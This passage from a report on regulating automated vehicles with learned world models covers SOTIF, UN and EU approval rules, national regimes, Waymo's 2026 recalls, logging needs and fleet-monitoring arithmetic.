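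Experience with driver assistance partly supports this argument. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) state in *ADAS L2 developments* that end-to-end systems may not meet every requirement of UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. They point to an exemption procedure in EU law for new technologies. A regulation based on a safety case may make such exemptions unnecessary, since the manufacturer can propose evidence that fits the design.

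*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are still difficult to apply consistently to complex, data-driven AI. If so, two manufacturers could both report that they followed the standards but mean quite different things by it.

An accident can be harder to investigate when the car uses an end-to-end network than when it has a separate world model and planner. Suppose two cars each hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The first car has a world model that outputs a probability $p$ of somebody stepping out, and a planner that slows down when $p$ exceeds 1.3 in 100,000. The log shows that $p$ was 1 in a million, so investigators know that the prediction was too low and the planner followed its rule. The second car has an end-to-end network, and its log contains only camera images and the chosen trajectory. Investigators can replay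 the images with the pedestrian in a different coat or in better light and check whether the trajectory changes, but they may need many attempts to find the feature responsible.

Recorded rollouts would help investigators with some designs. If the rollout shows an empty street, investigators know that the model left out the pedestrian, but not why. With a latent model, they could not read the rollout. If the model starts each prediction from random noise, they also need the original random seed to reproduce the prediction.

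The common view therefore seems right about how cars should behave but less convincing about evidence. Regulators could resolve much of this with a neutral rule that every manufacturer must be able to reproduce a recorded decision and trace a dangerous one to a cause it can correct. A conventional planner would often meet this rule easily, but an end-to-end network might not. Japan proposes to move in this direction by exploring explainability as a basis for root-cause analysis and corrective action, then discussing whether to amend Regulation 185 or revise the guidance.

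The group responsible for the next phase of the ADS rules will hold its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The agenda listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes end-to-end systems and an item that combines SOTIF with assessments of the competent and careful driver. Combining the two makes sense because the choice of reference driver determines which collisions count as evidence of an insufficiency. A separate task force on sharing scenario information is due to start work on 17 December. Manufacturers could use shared scenarios to learn about dangers that others have already found, though a scenario that makes one world model fail may not affect another.

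### The UN's work on AI and retraining

Another UN group is studying AI in regulated vehicle safety systems generally. It has compiled literature, definitions and a list of uses, and drafted guiding questions. Its main product will be a reference document, now an unfinished draft. In GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026), the group asks for more time to deliver it, until June 2027 at the latest.

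GlobalAutoRegs reports that, at an earlier session, members supported a catalogue of AI risks but asked for changes on bias, risk management and the effects of software updates. It also lists a paper on managing uncertainty from prediction to planning among China's submissions to the group.

The group's material conflicts most on retraining. A UN document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, states that regulated systems do not learn incrementally on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which must be verified, validated and assessed again before the manufacturer distributes it as a controlled software update. This is consistent with the evidence that retraining can make a model fail in scenarios it used to handle.

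In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a lighter approach called an *AI management system*. Authorities would check the manufacturer's processes for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring vehicles. The system would align with ISO 21448 and other standards. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would avoid AI tests for individual products and renewed approval of model updates.

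Auditing a manufacturer's process is more practical than assessing every version of its model. A manufacturer that retrained its model every month would need 12 assessments a year, and few authorities could examine each one in depth. But a good process can still produce a version with new faults, and an auditor could confirm that the manufacturer has a procedure for regression tests without knowing which scenarios the updated model no longer handles correctly.

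As a compromise, an authority could audit the process periodically and require a short report on each version. The report could list the tests that the old model passed and the new one fails, the results of replaying old recordings, and any change in how often the model and its safety check fail together. The authority could then examine only the updates with worrying results. Neither proposal goes into this much detail. The manufacturer would also still choose most of the tests.

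### The EU's earlier regulation

The EU has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, covers vehicles in a predefined area, trips between fixed hubs and automated valet parking. It requires the manufacturer to show that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life. Authorities assess the safety concept, the management system and the validation results, including those from virtual tests.

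The regulation uses "operational safety" to mean something very close to SOTIF. Its definition covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality", from disturbances such as fog, and from foreseeable misuse. Its example of an insufficiency is a false or missed detection. A misprediction fits the definition equally well, but an assessor who relied on the example might test the car's perception and overlook its predictions.

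Classifying scenarios this way could also lead an assessor to miss the problem. A *nominal* scenario is foreseeable and non-critical, while a *critical* one involves rare conditions or operational insufficiencies that lead to emergency operation. Passing a van with nobody in sight looks nominal. The scenario becomes critical when the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, but by then the planner has already failed to slow the car. A useful test would have to start earlier and check whether the car slows down while the street still looks empty.

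Under the EU's benchmark, which differs from the UN's, risk is unreasonable if its "overall level" is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose human drivers would cause four collisions with people stepping out of hidden areas per 10 million kilometres, including 0.4 with children at dusk. The automated car in the clause 7 table causes 2.85, including 2.0 with children at dusk. It causes fewer of these collisions overall, but five times as many with children at dusk. Whether it passes depends on whether "situations" means driving in the ODD as a whole or each kind of encounter separately.

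Eriksson (2026), of Lund University, criticises the regulation more fundamentally in *A Laboratory on the Road*. Eriksson argues that laboratory tests cannot fully reveal how an ADS will behave in open traffic, and says the regulation responds in three ways. It limits driving to an ODD, tests the behaviour of the whole system instead of its components' mechanisms, and relies on road tests and surveillance after sale. Relying on road tests and surveillance after sale removes the boundary between testing and deployment. In Eriksson's view, the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in a laboratory that keeps expanding.

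The arithmetic of rare events supports the factual part of this criticism. If the limit were one hazardous event per 100 million kilometres, a fleet that had driven 10 million kilometres without one would have covered only about a thirtieth of the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit.

ISO 21448 also accepts residual risk and monitoring after release, so uncertainty before deployment is not in itself a reason to reject the approach. The stronger objection is that the risk falls partly on people who, unlike passengers, did not choose to take it, such as a child behind a parked van. This supports limiting speed and fleet size until there is more evidence, and stating in the safety case which claims the developer has not yet demonstrated. The use cases in the 2022 text restrict where the vehicles may drive, but even a small operating area can contain many parked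 vans that hide pedestrians.

### National rules in the US, the UK and China

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve vehicles before sale. NHTSA intervenes mainly by investigating defects once vehicles are on the road. A safety case would not fit easily into this system. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, told NHTSA that safety cases need independent assessment, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its ADS is safe enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules on internal processes go beyond the traditional scope of federal safety standards, and that such rules would remain subjective even with third-party review.

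Despite this disagreement, both organisations want objective criteria for the comparison with a human driver. An independent assessor would also need them to reject a safety case consistently. Consumer Reports found in a 2024 survey that 79% of US adults at least somewhat supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, which would check whether the vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver. Such a test could expose many perception failures, but it would not cover the pedestrian behind the van, who cannot be detected before stepping out.

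NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, behavioural competencies and advanced testing methods. NHTSA's *Research and Rulemaking Activities* also mentions research on validating simulation models and on methods for training and validating AI. Both could eventually help an assessor judge a world model, but voluntary guidance would not oblige a manufacturer to submit the evidence.

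The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles* (2026), a consultation document from June, has sections on identifying careful and competent behaviours and on improving road safety overall. Using both is an advantage for SOTIF because a target for overall safety could hide a car's poor record with children at dusk, whereas a required behaviour such as slowing down beside parked vehicles would apply every time the car passed them. The list of behaviours would still cover only situations that somebody had thought of.

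China has gone furthest in setting binding dates. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, China's delegate had told the UN that its national rules would build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions.

Some of that detail concerns what a car must do when it can no longer continue. If the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over when required, the system must try to stop safely at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Similar rules apply to a Level 4 car, which may also have to reach a safe area. These rules could limit the harm when a learned component fails in a way the system can detect, for instance because snow has covered the cameras. In the parked-van example, nothing would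 trigger the manoeuvre in time, because the cameras work and the world model predicts an empty street.

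## Monitoring the system in service

When a car fails to anticipate a hidden pedestrian, there may be no sign of the mistake at the time, but the car's recordings can reveal it later. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 extends the SOTIF process into the operation phase, where developers monitor cars in the field, evaluate what they find and resolve new issues. Developers must decide how to do this for a learned world model, and the procedure described here is this report's own application of the clause.

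### What to watch

Accidents are the most obvious evidence, but they come late. Developers can also look for hazardous behaviour that harmed nobody, for misuse, and for changes in the ODD, such as a new type of delivery van. They need to check the assumptions behind the safety case too, including how often people step out from behind parked vehicles.

A world model provides another indicator, because developers can compare its predictions with what happened next. Suppose 3,800 cars, roughly the number in each of Waymo's 2026 recalls, each drive 300 kilometres a day, for a total of 1.14 million kilometres. On streets like those in the parked-van example, they would pass about 2.3 million parked vehicles a day, and somebody would step out on about 228 of those passes. If the model's probabilities for those passes added up to only 76, the developers would know within a day that it underestimates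 the danger by a factor of three. Its average prediction of 3.3 in 100,000 would still be above the planner's threshold of 1.3 in 100,000, so the cars would typically still slow down, and the developers could discover the error before it led to a collision.

Only four or five of the 228 people would be children at dusk, so that group needs its own total and more than a day of data. The comparison also leaves out the trajectories the planner rejected.

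The European Commission proposes more general *leading indicators*, which measure near misses and risky behaviour before they lead to harm. GlobalAutoRegs reports a test on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Neither measure would flag driving fast past the parked van, because the road ahead is clear until the pedestrian appears.

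### When an event reveals a new trigger

After a dangerous event, the developers first check for a malfunction, which ISO 26262 would cover. If there was none, they replay the recording in the same software version and change one feature at a time to isolate the trigger. They then look for that trigger in their clause 7 table.

Finding a trigger missing from the table moves the scenario from area 3 to area 2. The developers analyse it under clause 7, correct the system or restrict its use under clause 8, repeat the tests, and decide on release under clause 12. They can temporarily restrict the system's use before anyone understands the cause.

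Events that match an existing entry can also reveal a hidden trigger if they happen more often than predicted. The invented table for the parked van predicts 0.15 collisions with adults in daylight per 10 million kilometres, which the fleet covers in nine days. If two happened in that time, the developers should suspect a hidden trigger, such as coat colour, because the predicted chance of two or more is only about 1%. In a table with a hundred entries, though, one or two could look this unusual by chance.

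### Waymo's two recalls

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 illustrate this. Waymo left the "cause" field empty in its reports to NHTSA, the US regulator, and did not mention a world model, so the public record does not attribute either recall to one. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on world models and roadworks, warns against treating such events simply as world-model defects.

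The first recall followed a single event on 20 April, when an unoccupied car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away without injuring anyone.

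Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report on 6 May. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report.

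Waymo evidently knew that flooding was a hazard, since the car could detect it and Waymo called the new restrictions "additional". It may not have known that a car would drive on after detecting the water. If so, the scenario was in area 3 until 20 April and then moved to area 2. The restrictions make the scenario less likely but don't improve how the car handles it, so a sudden flood that the weather controls did not cover would still be hazardous.

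The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver, probably including many of the same cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo began a review on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It reported no collisions or injuries in these events, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*.

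The cause field is empty, but according to Waymo's description of the defect, the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance and to allow more remote assistance. It began updating the cars on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

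Whether the May events count as a new discovery depends on how Waymo had described the trigger in April. If Waymo had described it as a "freeway construction zone", the scenario was already in area 2 and the first correction was incomplete. If Waymo had described it as a "ramp closure sign", cones across a lane were still in area 3. DoNews recommends rebuilding each failure with different speeds, cone layouts and surrounding traffic, then testing the repaired system on all the variants. Such tests might have found the cone problem before May. The June software moves these scenarios to area 1 only if tests show that it handles them, and Waymo's report describes the changes but not the tests.

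### How fast a fleet finds rare triggers

A fleet of $N$ cars that each drive $d$ kilometres a day meets a trigger with a rate of $r$ per kilometre once every

$$\frac{1}{N\,d\,r} \text{ days}$$

on average. The table uses the same assumed fleet of 3,800 cars driving 300 kilometres a day.

| Rate of the trigger | Average time between encounters | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
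| 1 in 10 million km | 9 days | 26 days |
| 1 in 100 million km | 88 days | 9 months |
| 1 in a billion km | 2.4 years | 7.2 years |

These are average times to encounter a trigger, and noticing it can take longer. If the planner fails in 1 encounter in 20, the average wait for a failure is 20 times as long. Retraining also interrupts the search for triggers. A version that stays in service for a month covers about 34 million kilometres and has only a 3% chance of encountering a particular trigger that occurs once per billion kilometres.

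If there are 1,000 different triggers of that kind, the fleet will encounter one about once a day but rarely the same one twice. As with any heavy tail, correcting them one at a time would barely reduce the risk.

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, but 12 of the 13 construction-zone events happened on two days. One road closure can affect many cars within hours, before anyone has reviewed the first event. A fleet therefore needs an automatic alarm, such as one that closes a stretch of road to all its cars after a single unexplained entry into a construction zone.

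### What the logs must hold

DoNews also mentions a recall that comes closer to a misprediction. In 2025, Zoox recalled 270 robotaxis because their system had misjudged the path of a vehicle. To correct such a failure, engineers need to know whether the prediction was wrong or the planner made a bad choice despite a good prediction. Here is how they could tell the difference for a car that enters a closed lane:

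| What the log shows | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The cones are in the camera images but not in the internal state | The encoder missed them |
| The internal state includes the cones, but the rollout shows an open lane | The world model mispredicted |
| The rollout shows the closed lane, but the planner still chose it | The planner made the wrong choice |
| Every available trajectory was dangerous | The system proposed no safe option, or the car was already committed |

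The log has to include the sensor data, the internal state, every candidate trajectory with its prediction and score, and any intervention by a safety filter or remote operator. Engineers also need the software version and random seeds to reproduce a decision. With a latent model, they may have to train another network to find out whether the internal state represents a particular object, such as a traffic cone, and that network can also make mistakes.

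In the flooding case, the car detected the water and slowed down, so it did not completely miss the hazard. If the car used a world model, the model might have predicted that the car would get through, in which case it needs better predictions. Or the model might have predicted the risk correctly and the planner accepted it, in which case the planner needs to score such risks differently. The public record does not show which happened.

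Storing every prediction would take a lot of space. If a planner compared 1,024 candidates ten times a second and each prediction took 100 kilobytes, the car would produce about a gigabyte of predictions per second. It could keep only the last 30 seconds and save them after an event, but it would then lose the predictions from dangerous passes that ended without incident. Another option is to store the inputs and random seeds and recompute the predictions later, which works only if the calculation gives the same result outside the car.

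UN experts have developed requirements for a *data storage system for automated driving* under Regulation 185, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group preparing the next phase of the rules will probably take over this work. The requirements could naturally include such logs. Japan might resist. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in the related debate on crash recorders, Japan argued that the availability of more data does not by itself justify new requirements. But Japan has also raised the difficulty of finding root causes in end-to-end systems, which is a good reason to require the logs.

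### Reporting under Regulation 185

UN Regulation 185 would require continuous monitoring, according to AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences" (GlobalAutoRegs), with separate templates for short-term and periodic reports.

In its comments on the parallel global regulation, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the thresholds are too broad. It argues that an injury needing "medical attention" could include one treated with a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a car might need towing because of minor damage to a sensor. The Alliance prefers the thresholds that NHTSA already uses.

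For SOTIF, thresholds based on harm are more likely to be too narrow. The construction-zone events caused no reported collision or injury, yet they revealed a defect in 3,871 vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts are also working on turning monitored events into test scenarios and on guidance for occurrences in which a system drives outside its ODD. That guidance might cover a car in a closed construction zone, if the manufacturer had excluded such zones from the ODD.

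Reporting an event does not guarantee a correction. In May, the European Commission and its Joint Research Centre proposed guidance under which manufacturers would analyse every occurrence, then decide whether to change the system by weighing the consequences of the event against the impact of a change (GlobalAutoRegs). This is reasonable for a learned model, because retraining it to correct one rare failure can cause others. However, a manufacturer could also use the guidance to avoid an expensive fix. In October, the Commission proposed explicitly linking findings to corrective action and a review of the approval, which would make this harder.

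### Approving the corrected model

The UN document on AI treats a retrained model as a new version, so the manufacturer needs a new assessment before distributing it. UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, governs the distribution, and authorities certify the manufacturer's update management system under it. The manufacturer also has to determine whether each update affects an approved system, as a retrained world model that helps choose trajectories clearly does.

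It is less clear how large a change must be to require a full reassessment. The work list for the next phase of the rules, due in draft by January 2029, includes "system updates and thresholds". The Alliance also complains that the draft global regulation does not make clear how manufacturers should handle changes to the ODD after certification. This matters in emergencies, because Waymo's first response to both problems was to restrict where its cars could drive.

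Waymo began installing the construction-zone software eight days after deciding on the recall. The US requires no approval before such an update, and a full reassessment elsewhere could take much longer. A sensible compromise would let manufacturers restrict their cars immediately but require an assessment before they lift the restriction.

Releasing the update in stages would limit the damage from a new fault. If 190 of the 3,800 cars used the new version for a week, they would drive about 400,000 kilometres. They would have a 98% chance of revealing a fault that appears once every 100,000 kilometres, but only a 4% chance of revealing one that appears once every 10 million.

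### The public as part of the test

Monitoring finds some dangers only after they have harmed somebody, which supports Eriksson's criticism that the public become subjects in a laboratory. DoNews similarly criticises companies, on commercial grounds, for relying on a cycle of failures on the road, recalls and redeployment.

The size of the fleet affects how much harm a trigger causes. If developers learn of it only from the first collision, the expected number of collisions before they restrict the cars is

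$$1 + F\,r\,t,$$

where $F$ is the distance the fleet drives per day, $r$ is the collision rate per kilometre, and $t$ is the number of days until the restriction. In the parked-van example, collisions with children at dusk happen at a rate of 2 per 10 million kilometres. With the fleet of 3,800 cars, the first would happen after four or five days on average. If the developers then took 30 days to respond, they could expect about eight collisions in total. With 50 cars, the expected total would be only 1.1, but the first collision would take about 11 months to happen.

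A smaller fleet and a faster response reduce only the second term. To avoid the first collision, developers have to find the problem through tests or harmless warning signs, such as predicted probabilities that do not match how often people step out.

Some triggers are too rare for any practical test to find, so developers will inevitably discover some of them on public roads if the cars are to drive at all. Discovering a trigger this way is much harder to defend when developers can stage it on a closed track, as they can with a dummy for a child stepping out at dusk. Developers could state in the safety case how many collisions they expect before they would detect and restrict a trigger that occurs at a given rate, and regulators could limit fleet size accordingly.
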